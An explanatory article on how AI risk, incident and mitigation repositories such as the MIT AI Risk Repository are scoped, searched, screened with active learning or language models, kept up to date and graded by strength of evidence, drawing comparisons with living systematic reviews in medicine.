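# Keeping AI Risk Repositories Current, Deduplicated and Graded by Strength of Evidence

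## AI risk repositories and living systematic reviews

An AI risk repository is a structured public database of AI risks, incidents in which AI systems did harm, or measures for reducing the risks. Each entry is called a record. Governments, companies and researchers use these databases as reference points because the source documents are numerous and do not use terms consistently. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "privacy", which some authors use to mean that a model can leak sensitive information from its training data and others use to mean freedom from government surveillance.

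Medicine has a similar problem with its literature. Medical researchers developed the systematic review, and later the living systematic review, which they keep up to date. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team behind the largest collection of AI risks also calls its database "living". The comparison is limited because medical reviewers and the builders of AI risk repositories collect different things, and the content of a repository's records affects how much weight a policymaker can put on it.

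### Risks, incidents and mitigations

In these databases, a risk is a harm that a source document says AI could cause, even if it hasn't happened yet. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group that works closely with the University of Queensland, maintains the main collection, the MIT AI Risk Repository. The group's researchers look for published frameworks, meaning documents that list and classify AI risks, and copy out their categories and sub-categories.

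A record in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's database can be as short as a phrase, such as the sub-category "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information". According to the initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, each risk comes with the title and authors of its source document, a quotation with its page number, and codes from two taxonomies (sets of defined categories for sorting records). Coders use the Causal Taxonomy to mark whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. They use the Domain Taxonomy to choose among seven domains and 24 subdomains. The privacy record's wording matches subdomain 2.1, which covers systems that obtain, leak or correctly infer sensitive information.

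Incident databases start from events, and many now refer to definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to such harm.

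Incident 1695, a typical record in the AI Incident Database, concerns an AI medical scribe, a program that transcribes appointments. The scribe reportedly added a false claim of psychedelic-mushroom use to an Australian patient's medical record. The incident is linked to report 7975, an article that the Australian broadcaster ABC published in August 2026. The database numbers incidents and reports separately because one incident can receive a lot of coverage. When *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the database, incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, already had 18 reports.

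Two similar collections gather their records differently. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also includes public disputes and systems that are not AI in the narrow sense. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) describes it as an open-access living dataset of incidents covered by the media. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news platform Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. The monitor picks out incidents and hazards from these articles, so each record begins as a cluster of articles rather than a submission.

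A mitigation is an action intended to make an AI risk less likely or less harmful. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "risk mitigation" more broadly, for the whole process of prioritising, evaluating and implementing controls.) The MIT AI Risk Mitigation Repository has one record per mitigation, such as an anonymous channel for reporting safety concerns. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, the researchers link each mitigation to its source framework's title and authors, to supporting evidence, and to a category. They built the draft taxonomy by sorting 831 mitigations from 13 existing frameworks into 23 subcategories under four main categories: governance and oversight, technical and security controls, operational processes, and transparency and accountability. The reporting channel belongs under whistleblower protection, within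 governance and oversight.

| Repository | One record is | Size | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | a risk category or sub-category from a framework | 1,725 risks from 74 documents | March 2026 | Slattery and colleagues |
| AI Incident Database | an incident with one or more reports | incident numbers up to 1697, report numbers up to 7977 | September 21, 2026 | AI Incident Database |
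| AIAAIC | an incident or controversy in the media | more than 2,200 | October 2026 | *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | an incident or hazard from a cluster of news articles | running feed | continuous | OECD |
| MIT AI Risk Mitigation Repository | a measure from a framework | 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks | draft taxonomy, undated | MIT AI Risk Initiative |

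These sizes are not comparable, and some are less exact than they appear. The figures for the AI Incident Database are the highest identification numbers in use, which may not equal the number of live records. The 1,725 risks include both broad headings such as "Privacy risks" and the finer entries beneath them. When Slattery and colleagues applied the Causal Taxonomy, they discarded 87 of the 1,725 because the entries did not fit the team's definition of a risk. For example, one source document listed "Governance - Regulation" without describing how regulation was a risk. A further 136 had too little information to code. The 1,725 count is for Version 4 of the repository, the latest release, from December 2025.

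### What a systematic review does, and what "living" adds

A systematic review is a study that finds, selects and combines the research on a question using methods fixed in advance. The reviewers first publish a protocol that sets out the question, the inclusion rules and the methods, so that readers can see any later change made to suit the results. They search widely, then screen the documents they find, usually by title and abstract first and then by full text. They extract the same items of information from each document that passes, judge how sound each study is, weigh conflicting findings, and combine the results into an answer.

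The MIT researchers closely followed the early steps of a systematic review. Slattery and colleagues retrieved 17,288 unique articles, screened 7,945 with help from machine learning, read 91 in full and kept 43. But while a medical review gathers studies that measured something, such as deaths among patients who did and did not receive a drug, the MIT team gathered frameworks, which name and sort risks and have no such results to appraise or combine. The team also excluded documents about a single category of risk, where a careful measurement of one risk would normally appear. That is reasonable for a project meant to collect and organise a scattered vocabulary, but "systematic" here describes the search, and a reader cannot infer from it that the risks are real or large.

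A living systematic review is one whose authors repeat the search and revise the review as new research appears. Elliott and Safford (2022) justify the extra work in *Strengthening Policy by Bringing Evidence to Life*, a proposal to the US government, on the grounds that conventional reviews often take more than a year to produce, go out of date quickly, and are updated every four or five years, if at all. For a living review, a team first completes an ordinary review, typically in 3 to 12 months, and then commits to updating it at an interval that suits its users, such as once a month. Software monitors the literature for new studies, and the team adds them using the same methods as in the original review.

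A living review needs funding for as long as it is kept up to date. Elliott and Safford advise at least two years of funding, and note that a living review without follow-on funding can revert to an ordinary static one. AI risk meets all three conditions under which they see most value in living reviews: evidence is emerging rapidly, current evidence is uncertain, and new research might change policy.

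By that standard, the MIT risk repository counts as living only in a looser sense. After the original search, it grew through expert recommendations. Experts suggested 122 more documents between May 2024 and December 2025, and Slattery and colleagues included 31 of them. Adding documents this way takes little work, but it misses any that the experts have overlooked, which a repeated search might find.

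Many medical reviewers use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Certainty here means how confident one can be that a finding is close to the truth. Each rating covers the whole body of evidence on one outcome, so reviewers can rate certainty as high for one effect of a treatment and very low for another in the same review.

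### Four claims that a record can support

Raters need to know which claim they are rating before they can rate the certainty of a record. A record may show that someone proposed a risk, that a harm occurred, how often the harm occurs, or that a mitigation works. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others, and most misreadings of repositories come from assuming that it does.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the quotations and page numbers in its risk database as "supporting evidence". They show that a particular author named a particular risk, but they are not evidence of how likely the harm is. The number of authors who name a risk is also a limited guide to its seriousness. Slattery and colleagues found AI welfare in 3% of frameworks and risks from interactions among several AI systems in 7%. Those percentages measure what writers have paid attention to, and a risk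 can be serious long before many people write about it.

Showing that an AI harm occurred requires evidence that specific damage happened and that an AI system contributed to it. The quality of this evidence varies by incident. Incident 1697 in the AI Incident Database, about a former California police officer who tracked a woman and her romantic partners, rests on a district attorney's announcement of a guilty plea. The plea establishes that the officer misused confidential police databases, but the editors still use "reportedly" in the incident's title when describing the license-plate reader system. For the medical scribe incident, the database's front page shows a single news article. Even when an incident is heavily covered, its cause may remain in dispute. McGregor observed that people disagreed about how much technology and human factors were each to blame for the Boeing crashes.

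Frequency is harder still, because a rate needs a denominator as well as a count. Atherton (2026), who writes periodic roundups for the AI Incident Database, reported that it added 148 incident numbers from May through July 2026. These included a cluster of reports from Kosovo and older events that the editors were catching up on, so a plot of the entries by date would show a surge that partly reflects the editors' work schedule. Atherton also told TIME that journalists cover only some real incidents and that not all of those reach the database. Counts for past years also keep changing, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns.

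*AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a presentation on the OECD monitor, reports that the number of incidents is rising while their share of all AI-related events in the system has stayed stable. The stable share suggests that the news contains more about AI of every kind, so the rising count alone does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous. Neither figure gives the rate of harm per person exposed or per use of an AI system, because both the incidents and the total events are drawn from news coverage.

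Showing that a mitigation works requires comparing what happens with it in place to what happens, or would have happened, without it. A list of recommended measures contains no such comparison. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, provides more than a list by recording whether researchers had only proposed each countermeasure, had designed or implemented it, or had evaluated it. This distinction is useful, but the "evaluated" category doesn't indicate what the evaluation found or whether it examined actual harm. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) extends the MIT mitigation taxonomy with measures that organisations took after real incidents. These records show that an organisation acted, but not whether the action prevented a second incident.

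The MIT AI Risk Initiative makes some of these distinctions in its guidance for AI assistants that answer questions from its data. It tells them to distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks and to "clearly separate mitigation actions from evidence about their effectiveness".

### Who uses the records, and what goes wrong

Many users of these repositories never see the source documents. Companies use the MIT data for internal risk assessments and to design controls. Policymakers use it to map risks against legislation, and researchers use it to build new taxonomies and audits. Incident data also reach a wider public. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) lists the 2026 *World Disasters Report* and *Time* magazine among the publications where its classifications have appeared. Product teams can use incident data too. McGregor described a risk officer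 at a social network who searches the database before launching automatic translation. The officer finds that a user's "good morning" was once translated as "attack them", which led to the user's arrest, and learns to label machine translations clearly. *RiskLens* (2026) automates this kind of search by matching past incidents to a description of a new product.

Stale records harm the products that people build from them. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, built its Harmonized Controls Framework partly on the MIT risk repository when it held about 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks, according to the company's head of AI on MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page. The repository now covers 74 frameworks. Unless Credo AI has consulted it again since, the risks from the nine added frameworks have not influenced its controls. The problem is easy to miss, and the MIT page itself still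 gives the older totals for the database.

Duplicates distort any argument that relies on counting entries. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) points out that the MIT repository preserves the wording of its sources, so equivalent concepts from different frameworks appear as separate entries. Slattery and colleagues describe the repository's 1,725 entries as "distinct risks", but the number of different risks must be smaller. Suppose that ten frameworks list leaks of personal data and one lists collusion between AI agents. A regulator who ranks priorities by number of entries would put privacy far ahead only because ten authors covered a familiar subject.

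When records are ungraded, a user cannot tell a tested measure from a suggestion. The examples in the MIT mitigation taxonomy include identity checks on customers and plans for redistributing windfall profits, but their inclusion is not evidence that either has reduced harm. Corporate disclosures help little. *Unmitigated?* (2026) found that 71 of the world's 100 largest companies publicly reported some AI mitigation but rarely linked it to a specific risk, so outsiders cannot judge whether the measure is adequate.

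## Setting the scope and finding the sources

People building an AI risk repository decide much of what it can contain before they extract any records. They choose a question, write rules for which documents qualify, and pick the search terms and databases. Each choice excludes documents, and users of the finished repository cannot see which ones. A risk may be missing because nobody has written about it, or because the only documents about it are in a language the search didn't cover, such as Portuguese.

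Slattery and colleagues published the rules, search terms and counts behind the MIT AI Risk Repository, so readers can follow the original 2024 search from start to finish and see where documents dropped out.

### The question and the inclusion rules

The MIT team asked which frameworks classify the risks of AI and which risks they list. Its definition of AI risk, which follows the Society for Risk Analysis, covers any "possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. Because this definition is very broad, the team needed inclusion rules to narrow the scope.

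To qualify, a document had to focus on proposing a new framework, taxonomy or other structured classification of AI risks, and the risks had to apply across several locations and industries. The team skipped book chapters, theses, commentaries, editorials and protocols because pilot searches suggested that they would add to the screening without adding relevant documents. It also had several exclusions based on language and content:

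| Left out | Team's reason | Example of a document this removes |
|---|---|---|
| Documents not in English | cost of retrieving and translating them | a regulator's framework with no English edition |
| Documents about one sector or location | the aim was a broad classification | a taxonomy of risks in medical diagnosis |
| Documents about one AI tool | same | a paper on the risks of the image generator DALL-E |
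| Documents that only discuss existing frameworks | the team wanted risks from their original source | a survey of other people's taxonomies |
| Documents about one category of risk (added after registration) | to keep only the most relevant documents | a classification of types of unfair decision-making |
| Documents about sources of risk or risk assessment (added after registration) | same | a guide to how companies should assess AI risk |

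The language rule is hard to evaluate because nobody knows how many documents it excluded. The team built the English filter into the Scopus search, so documents in other languages never appeared in those results and couldn't be counted. A repository team that can't afford translation could still run the search once without the filter and report the difference, which would give users in other countries at least some idea of how much is missing.

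Excluding single-sector documents is easier to defend. A hospital that wants to know the risks of diagnostic software is better served by a specialised taxonomy, and Slattery and colleagues make the same point. But because of this rule, a medical risk's absence from the repository is only weak evidence that the medical literature has overlooked it.

Excluding documents that cover only one category of risk affects the repository's statistics as well as its contents. For example, only 7% of the frameworks mention risks from interactions among several AI systems. If researchers mostly write about those risks in papers devoted to them, the rule leaves those papers out and makes the subject look more neglected than it is.

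The team registered its protocol in April 2024 on the Open Science Framework, a public archive for research plans and data, and ran its searches on April 4. It added two of the exclusions in the table after registration, the kind of change that registering a protocol is meant to make visible.

There is little reason to suspect an ulterior motive here, because the repository does not estimate an effect that a convenient exclusion could inflate, and Slattery and colleagues disclose both changes. But the changes did affect which documents were included, since the team gave both as reasons for rejecting documents after reading them in full. A maintainer who has to change the rules midway should report how many documents each change removed, so that users who disagree with a change can judge its effect.

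### Search terms and databases

To match the search string, a document needed at least one term from each of three groups in its title, abstract or keywords. The first group names the technology: "artificial intelligence", "AI", "artificial general intelligence" or "AGI". The second describes the type of document: "framework", "review" or any word that begins with "taxonom". The third is "risk", "harm" or "hazard".

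Search terms always involve a trade-off between sensitivity (catching the relevant documents) and specificity (keeping out the rest). A paper that uses only the terms "language models" and "threats" doesn't match this string, however relevant it is. Yet "AI", "review" and "risk" occur together in many medical abstracts, where the risk is usually a patient's risk of disease. Slattery and colleagues chose the terms by trying alternatives and looking for a workable balance. Anyone repeating the search needs the exact string as printed, because the accompanying description also lists "overview" as a search term, which the string does not contain.

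The team searched Scopus, a large index of academic literature, and seven preprint databases: arXiv, SSRN, Research Square, medRxiv, TechRxiv, bioRxiv and ChemRxiv. They found 13,171 records. These sources suit a field that publishes quickly. Of the 74 documents now in the repository, 26 are preprints and only 25 are peer-reviewed journal articles. The sources are less suited to finding government and company publications, because governments and companies often publish only on their own websites. The repository includes 15 reports, and a team that relied on academic databases alone could expect to miss many such reports.

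A simple way to check a search string is to list a few documents it should find before running it, then see whether it finds them. Reviewers call these documents key papers. The MIT team had four, one of which mattered a great deal during screening.

### Active learning and the SAFE stopping rule

Nearly all of the 13,171 titles and abstracts were irrelevant, so the MIT team used active learning, in which software ranks the unread records by how likely they are to be relevant. A person reads the top record and marks it relevant or irrelevant, and the software uses each decision to rank the remaining records again. If the ranking is good, most of the relevant records come up early and the reader can stop long before the end.

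It is hard to know when to stop reading, because nobody knows how many relevant records remain unread. The MIT team followed a four-phase procedure called SAFE, which Boetje and van de Schoot developed with comments from 26 information specialists, data scientists and reviewers and describe in *The SAFE procedure* (2024).

In the first phase, reviewers screen a random sample of the records to train the software. The two MIT screeners each labelled 1% of the search results, 264 records in total. The sample also gives a rough estimate of how many records are relevant. For example, if one record in a sample of 132 were relevant, the estimate for all 13,171 would be about 100.

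The second phase is the active learning itself. Reviewers continue until the search meets four conditions at the same time:

| Stopping condition | What happened in the MIT search |
|---|---|
| Reviewers have marked all the key papers as relevant | not met: only three of the four had come up |
| Reviewers have screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant records | met |
| Reviewers have screened at least 10% of all records (about 1,317 here) | met |
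| The last 50 records contained nothing relevant | met |

The software had ranked the fourth key paper several thousand places further down, which Slattery and colleagues attribute to a bug with the model. Boetje and van de Schoot describe another way a relevant record can be ranked near the bottom. The simple model the MIT team used first, ASReview's default, scores a record by its individual words, giving more weight to those that are common in that record and rare elsewhere. An abstract that expresses a familiar idea in unfamiliar words can therefore score badly.

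SAFE's third phase is meant to deal with this problem. Reviewers switch to a different model, train it on the decisions they have made, and use it to re-rank the unread records. The MIT team switched to a neural network that works from a numerical representation of each text's meaning. Both screeners found the missing key paper within the first two records in the new ranking. They continued until they had read another 50 irrelevant records in a row.

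In the fourth phase, reviewers use the software to search the records they rejected for any mistakes. The MIT screeners again stopped after 50 records with nothing relevant.

The missing paper is good evidence for switching models, and also evidence against relying on a run of irrelevant records as a sign to stop screening. The screeners had already seen 50 irrelevant records in a row and met two of the other conditions while a paper they considered essential was still thousands of places further down the ranking. They knew something was wrong only because they had listed that paper beforehand. A relevant paper that nobody had listed could have stayed far down the ranking unless the second model happened to move it up too.

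Slattery and colleagues write that the four conditions aim for a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that the screeners would find 95% of the relevant records. The MIT team did not measure whether it reached this target. Boetje and van de Schoot are more cautious. They present the figures of 1%, 10% and 50 as examples to adapt, recommend a longer run where missing a record would be costly, and acknowledge that they had not compared SAFE with other stopping rules.

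### How many relevant documents could be left

The MIT team retrieved 17,288 records, including those from citation searching and experts. It screened 7,945 and never read the other 9,343. The unread records all appear to come from the database search, because the team used the software there and one author screened everything from the other routes by hand. If so, about 71% of the database results went unread.

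It is natural to ask how many relevant documents are among the 9,343. A run of 50 irrelevant records sounds reassuring, but even under generous assumptions it doesn't rule out very much. Suppose that the 50 were a random sample of the unread records, and that a share *p* of the unread records is relevant. The chance that a random sample of *n* records contains nothing relevant is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

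*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 50, *p* is 5.8%, or about 540 of the 9,343 records. This is a 95% confidence upper bound, not an estimate, and the true number could be zero. Still, 540 is a lot for a review that included 43 documents.

A larger sample brings the bound down quickly at first. With 300 random records and nothing relevant among them, *p* falls to about 1%, or 93 documents. At a minute per abstract, that check would take one person five hours. But relevant records are so rare that the team would have to read well over 2,000 more records to rule out even ten missed documents. If the sample of 300 contained one relevant record, the best estimate would be about 31 missed documents and the upper bound would rise to nearly 150.

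The figure of 540 does not describe the MIT team's search, however, because its run of 50 was not a random sample. The software showed the screeners those 50 records because it had ranked them above the rest. If the ranking was sound, the records further down are even less likely to be relevant, and the true number of missed documents is probably far below 540. If the ranking placed some relevant records too low, as it did the fourth key paper, they could be clustered near the bottom, and the run contains no information about them. A run of irrelevant records therefore supports a bound on the number of missed documents only if one already trusts the ranking.

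A random sample of the unread records doesn't depend on the software's ranking, because every record has the same chance of selection. It is therefore a useful addition to SAFE for anyone maintaining a repository. If the MIT team kept its search results, it could still draw such a sample now. Two people should read the sample, since Boetje and van de Schoot cite research in which human screeners missed around 10% of relevant records.

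"Relevant" in these calculations means that a title and abstract look promising enough to justify a full read. The MIT team read 91 documents in full and fewer than half qualified, so 93 missed abstracts would probably mean fewer than 93 missing frameworks.

### Following citations and asking experts

After screening, the MIT team looked for more documents in the reference lists of those it had found (backwards searching) and in later work that cited them (forwards searching). It also sent the preliminary list to the documents' authors and other experts, and asked what it had overlooked.

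Searching citations and consulting experts produced about half of the original collection. Of the 43 documents, 21 came from the database search, 13 from citations and 9 from experts. The effort per document was similar. The screeners read about 3,800 database records to find 21 documents, roughly one in 180, and one author went through 4,192 records from citations and experts to find the other 22, roughly one in 190.

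The team could also use the 22 additional documents to test its database search. Some may never have been in the databases, and others may have used words that the search string did not cover. But some could be among the 9,343 records that the search found and the team left unread because of its stopping rule. The team could count these by looking up the 22 titles in the unread records.

Citation searches and expert recommendations have their own bias towards work that is already well connected. Authors cite people they know of, so a framework from outside those circles may have few citations to follow. The specialists who commented on SAFE warned that experts asked for a field's most important papers might likewise name their colleagues' work. For that reason, Boetje and van de Schoot advise against training the software on key papers and use those papers only to check the result. The MIT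 team's 4,192 records from citations and experts also had only one reader, whereas two people had independently screened the records from the databases.

The same group's first search for mitigations relied mainly on well-known documents, and most of the 13 it included came from the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) describes the search as a "rapid evidence scan". The team started with documents it already considered eligible, checked their reference lists, and looked for work by high-profile authors and organisations. It then screened the candidates informally.

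This was a reasonable way to draft a taxonomy quickly, but the resulting database depends heavily on a few choices of document. Two government documents, one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and one from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, supplied 373 of the 831 mitigations, or 45%. The database would look quite different if the team had replaced either one with another document. It is also impossible to estimate from the database's size how many frameworks the team missed, because there was no defined set of search results to sample. The team announced in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's web summary of the scan, that a systematic review would follow, drawing on peer-reviewed literature, grey literature (documents published outside academic journals) and expert consultation.

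### Language models as screeners

Active learning saves work by leaving the lowest-ranked records unread. A large language model can instead apply the inclusion rules to every title and abstract and mark each record for inclusion or exclusion. No records would go unread, but any relevant document that the model wrongly rejected would still be missed.

The most important measure for this purpose is recall (also called sensitivity), the share of relevant records that the screener keeps. Precision is the share of kept records that are relevant. Low precision wastes time because people have to read the extra records, but they can correct those errors as they read. They can't do the same for a relevant record that the model has thrown out, because they never see it.

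Published results look good on recall. *The Phases of Living Evidence Synthesis Using AI* (2026), a review of 24 studies of AI and semi-automated tools in living reviews, found a mean recall of 96.24% across the nine studies used for this figure. At that rate, a search with 100 relevant documents would miss about four. But precision ranged from 0.2% to 100%, and at the low end a person would have to read 500 records to find one relevant document.

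The 96% average covers simpler classifiers as well as language models, so it is not a figure for language models alone. Some of those classifiers were built to recognise randomised medical trials. AI risk frameworks use much looser vocabulary than reports of such trials, which tend to use standard terms. The average is also rough, because the reviewers took the midpoint wherever a study reported a range.

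In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) note that earlier research on screening with language models had produced inconsistent results, and suggest that instructions alone may not give a model enough context. They therefore further trained a small open model, with 1.2 billion parameters, on decisions from a single review in which people had rated more than 8,500 titles and abstracts. Its weighted F1 score was 80.79% higher than the original model's.

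It is hard to tell from that gain how many relevant documents the model would miss. An F1 score combines precision and recall. The weighted version averages the scores for included and excluded records in proportion to their numbers, so the excluded records, which are far more numerous, dominate. If 20 of 1,000 records were relevant, a model that rejected all 1,000 would have a weighted F1 of about 0.97 out of 1 and a recall of zero. The gain is also large partly because the untrained model scored poorly. Since the score cannot exceed 1, the untrained model must have scored below about 0.56.

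A repository team would learn more from a test on a subject with similarly loose vocabulary than from one on medical trials. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) is such a test, and it examines run-to-run consistency as well as the trade-off between recall and workload. Consistency matters especially for a living repository, because if a model answers the same question differently on different days, a document's inclusion depends partly on when the team ran the search.

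One way to test a screening tool is to replay a review that people have already screened in full. *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening* did this for active learning, using records from a review of dementia care and a stopping rule based partly on SAFE. The reviewer who had done most of the original screening also screened the records the software offered. This kept the inclusion rules consistent, but it may have made the results look better than they would with a new reader, because the reviewer might have remembered earlier decisions.

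A model that screens documents well may still be unreliable at the next step, copying the records out of them. Saeri and colleagues compared language models' extractions with their own manual ones. The models sometimes invented mitigations, merged separate ones or left some out, and the team went back to extracting by hand. The models were more helpful at suggesting a category for each mitigation, because an author reviewed every suggestion. Models have improved a great deal since that paper appeared in December 2025, so the errors may be rarer now, but a team would have to repeat the comparison to find out.

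The MIT repository's team is well placed to run a test of its own because it already has human decisions on 7,945 records. It could run a current model over those records, measure how many of the known relevant documents the model keeps, and then run the model over the 9,343 records that nobody has read. People would only need to check the records the model flagged.

Even if the model kept all 74 documents now in the repository, its recall on the documents still missing would be uncertain. The same calculation as before would put recall above 96% with 95% confidence, but only if the 74 resemble the missing documents. They may not, since they are the ones that earlier methods found. The list of included documents has also been public for some time, so a model could recognise them from its training data without applying the inclusion rules. A fairer test would include frameworks published after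 the model was trained.

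## Updating the repository and recording each change

A database search captures the literature as it stood on one day. The MIT team ran its search on April 4, 2024, and researchers, companies and governments have kept publishing frameworks since. Maintainers therefore have to decide how often and where to look for new documents, and how to tell users what has changed. They should also decide in advance when to stop updating, because many teams that promise continual updates manage one or none.

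### Schedules, triggers and sources

A team can update on a fixed schedule, in response to a trigger, or continuously. With a fixed schedule, users know how out of date the contents could be, and the team and its funder can plan the work, but an important document may not be added for months. Updating in response to a trigger, such as a major government report, concentrates the work on documents that matter. But someone has to watch for triggers, and if no update appears, users can't tell whether there was no trigger or the team missed it. Continuous updating has the shortest delay, but it needs staff all year round, and the contents can change while someone is citing them.

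*Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)* (Akl, Khabsa and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist of what to report in a living review. It cites a survey of 76 living reviews in which 33 gave a fixed update schedule, with a median interval of three months. A schedule needs to be unambiguous to be useful. *Trace amine-associated receptor 1 (TAAR1) agonists for psychosis* (Siafis, McCutcheon and colleagues, 2023), a protocol for a living review of a new class of drugs, calls for "trimonthly" updates, which could mean every three months or three times a month.

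Different steps of an update can follow different schedules. One team reviewing COVID-19 treatments, quoted by Akl and colleagues, planned to search, screen and extract data daily, post new results online weekly, and republish the formal review at least every six months, or sooner if the certainty of the evidence changed. A similar split would suit a small team with an AI risk repository, which could search and screen monthly to keep reading from piling up and release a numbered version twice a year.

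It is sensible to take recommendations all year and rerun the full search at a stated interval. Recommendations take less effort but favour well-connected work, while a search can find authors whom nobody on the team knows. A rerun takes less effort than the original search because it only has to cover records added since then.

Medical reviewers often republish only when new evidence alters a conclusion, because a full update requires new analyses and another round of peer review. This rule is hard to apply to a risk repository, which has no effect estimate to change. A maintainer could instead republish when a risk fits no existing category, when a previously hypothetical risk causes its first documented harm, or when a source document is withdrawn. Major model releases might also justify republishing, since they can make older evidence obsolete, but *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*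 (2026) leaves open which releases should count.

Routine changes take little effort to publish on a website, so there is little reason to hold them back. During the pandemic, the journal *Annals of Internal Medicine* published short alerts when the conclusions of a living review stayed the same and longer updates when they changed. A repository could adopt the same compromise.

### Why living reviews stall

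Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of health research, helped to pioneer living reviews and published 25 of them on COVID-19. *Cochrane's COVID-19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) reports that, as of June 2023, 13 of these had no updates, eight had one, and four had more than one. Six review teams had announced that they would publish updates every four to six months, and one kept to that schedule.

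De Silva and colleagues checked 16 of the reviews against another team's list of randomised trials, kept for Australia's COVID-19 guidelines. They found 241 trials that met the reviews' inclusion criteria. The reviews had already dealt with 118 of these and listed four as awaiting assessment. The other 119 (49%) were missing. Most of the missing trials came out after the latest version of the review. Another 49 came out while the review was awaiting publication, so a review could be out of date when published even if its team had searched on time.

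A missing trial does not necessarily make a conclusion wrong. The review authors whom De Silva and colleagues interviewed believed their conclusions still held, but readers had no way to check. That belief is open to some doubt, because among the 12 reviews with at least one update, conclusions were reported as changed in six and unchanged in two, with no information for the other four. These figures probably overstate how often new evidence changes a conclusion, since a team is more likely to finish an update when it has something new to report.

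The interviewed authors said they fell behind because funding ended, clinicians went back to their normal work, and search results took too long to screen. One team stopped updating its review because low-quality studies kept arriving without improving what it could tell people. Editorial delays also slowed publication. Cochrane published 18 of the 19 versions submitted before October 2021 within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later. Only six authors took part in the interviews, though they had worked on 14 of the 25 reviews.

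The problem isn't confined to COVID-19, which was an unusual setting because the urgency faded as the pandemic went on. De Silva and colleagues cite an analysis of 213 living reviews on all subjects in which only 38% had been updated, compared with Cochrane's 48%. Two of the three authors helped write Cochrane's guidance on living reviews and all three support the method, so hostility to it is unlikely to explain the poor results.

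### A review that kept going

Cochrane's review of e-cigarettes for quitting smoking did much better. Its team ran 30 monthly searches and published three full updates, according to *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024).

At the start of each month, software automatically searches three of the databases and returns only the records added since the last search. Two people independently screen the results within a week. The team then extracts data from any new study straight away, even with no plans to publish an update. By the time an update is due, much of the work is done. Three core researchers meet weekly to keep the work on schedule, and the charity Cancer Research UK funds the project.

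The team decided in advance to do a full update when the interpretation or certainty of a result changed, or when a study covered something new, such as the first trial in pregnant women. It aims to publish within three months of the search that prompted the update. Once an update is under way, Butler and colleagues interrupt it only for evidence that meets preset rules, such as a sign of a new serious side effect. Other studies wait for the next update. Without such a rule, a steady supply of new studies could delay publication indefinitely.

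The team posts each month's eligible studies in a spreadsheet and in short briefing documents, and discusses them on a podcast, so readers can learn what the searches have found before the next full update. In the COVID-19 group, by contrast, only one review gave readers a way to see studies identified after publication. It also used a public spreadsheet, so the problem is inexpensive to fix.

It is hard to tell which of these practices made the difference, because the account comes from the team and covers only one review. The review's subject also had few relevant trials when the living phase began. AI risk looks more like the COVID-19 literature, with many documents of uneven quality, so a repository team that copied the monthly routine would have far more to read. Even so, several of the practices address problems that the stalled teams described. Automation and weekly deadlines keep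 the screening manageable, and dedicated funding means the work does not depend on spare time.

### The MIT repository's version history

The MIT AI Risk Repository has had three updates since its first release, a better record than most of the COVID-19 reviews. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), which announced Version 4, gives the history. The last column below adds up the approximate increments.

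| Version | Released | Frameworks added | Risk categories added | Sum so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | about 770 | 770 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | about 300 | 1,070 |
| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | about 600 | 1,670 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | about 200 | 1,870 |

In *Repository Updates* (2024), which announced Version 2, the MIT AI Risk Initiative said it intended to publish an update every quarter in 2025, but only two followed. By March 2026, Slattery and colleagues described the routine as two review cycles a year, which is closer to what the team had achieved.

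The later additions all came through recommendations. The team included 22 of the 44 documents (50%) that people suggested between May 2024 and March 2025, but only 9 of the 78 (12%) suggested from then until December 2025. The experts may have already named most of the frameworks they knew, or more people may have been suggesting documents without reading the inclusion rules. Neither explanation would show that few frameworks are missing, because the suggestions are not a sample of the literature.

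The team does not appear to have rerun its database search, though it may have done so without announcing it. Slattery and colleagues describe only the original search and the expert consultation that followed, in a paper published almost two years after the search. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's guide to its website lists work from April 2026 but gives December 2025 as the latest repository update. If the team has not searched again, the search was 32 months old by December 2026.

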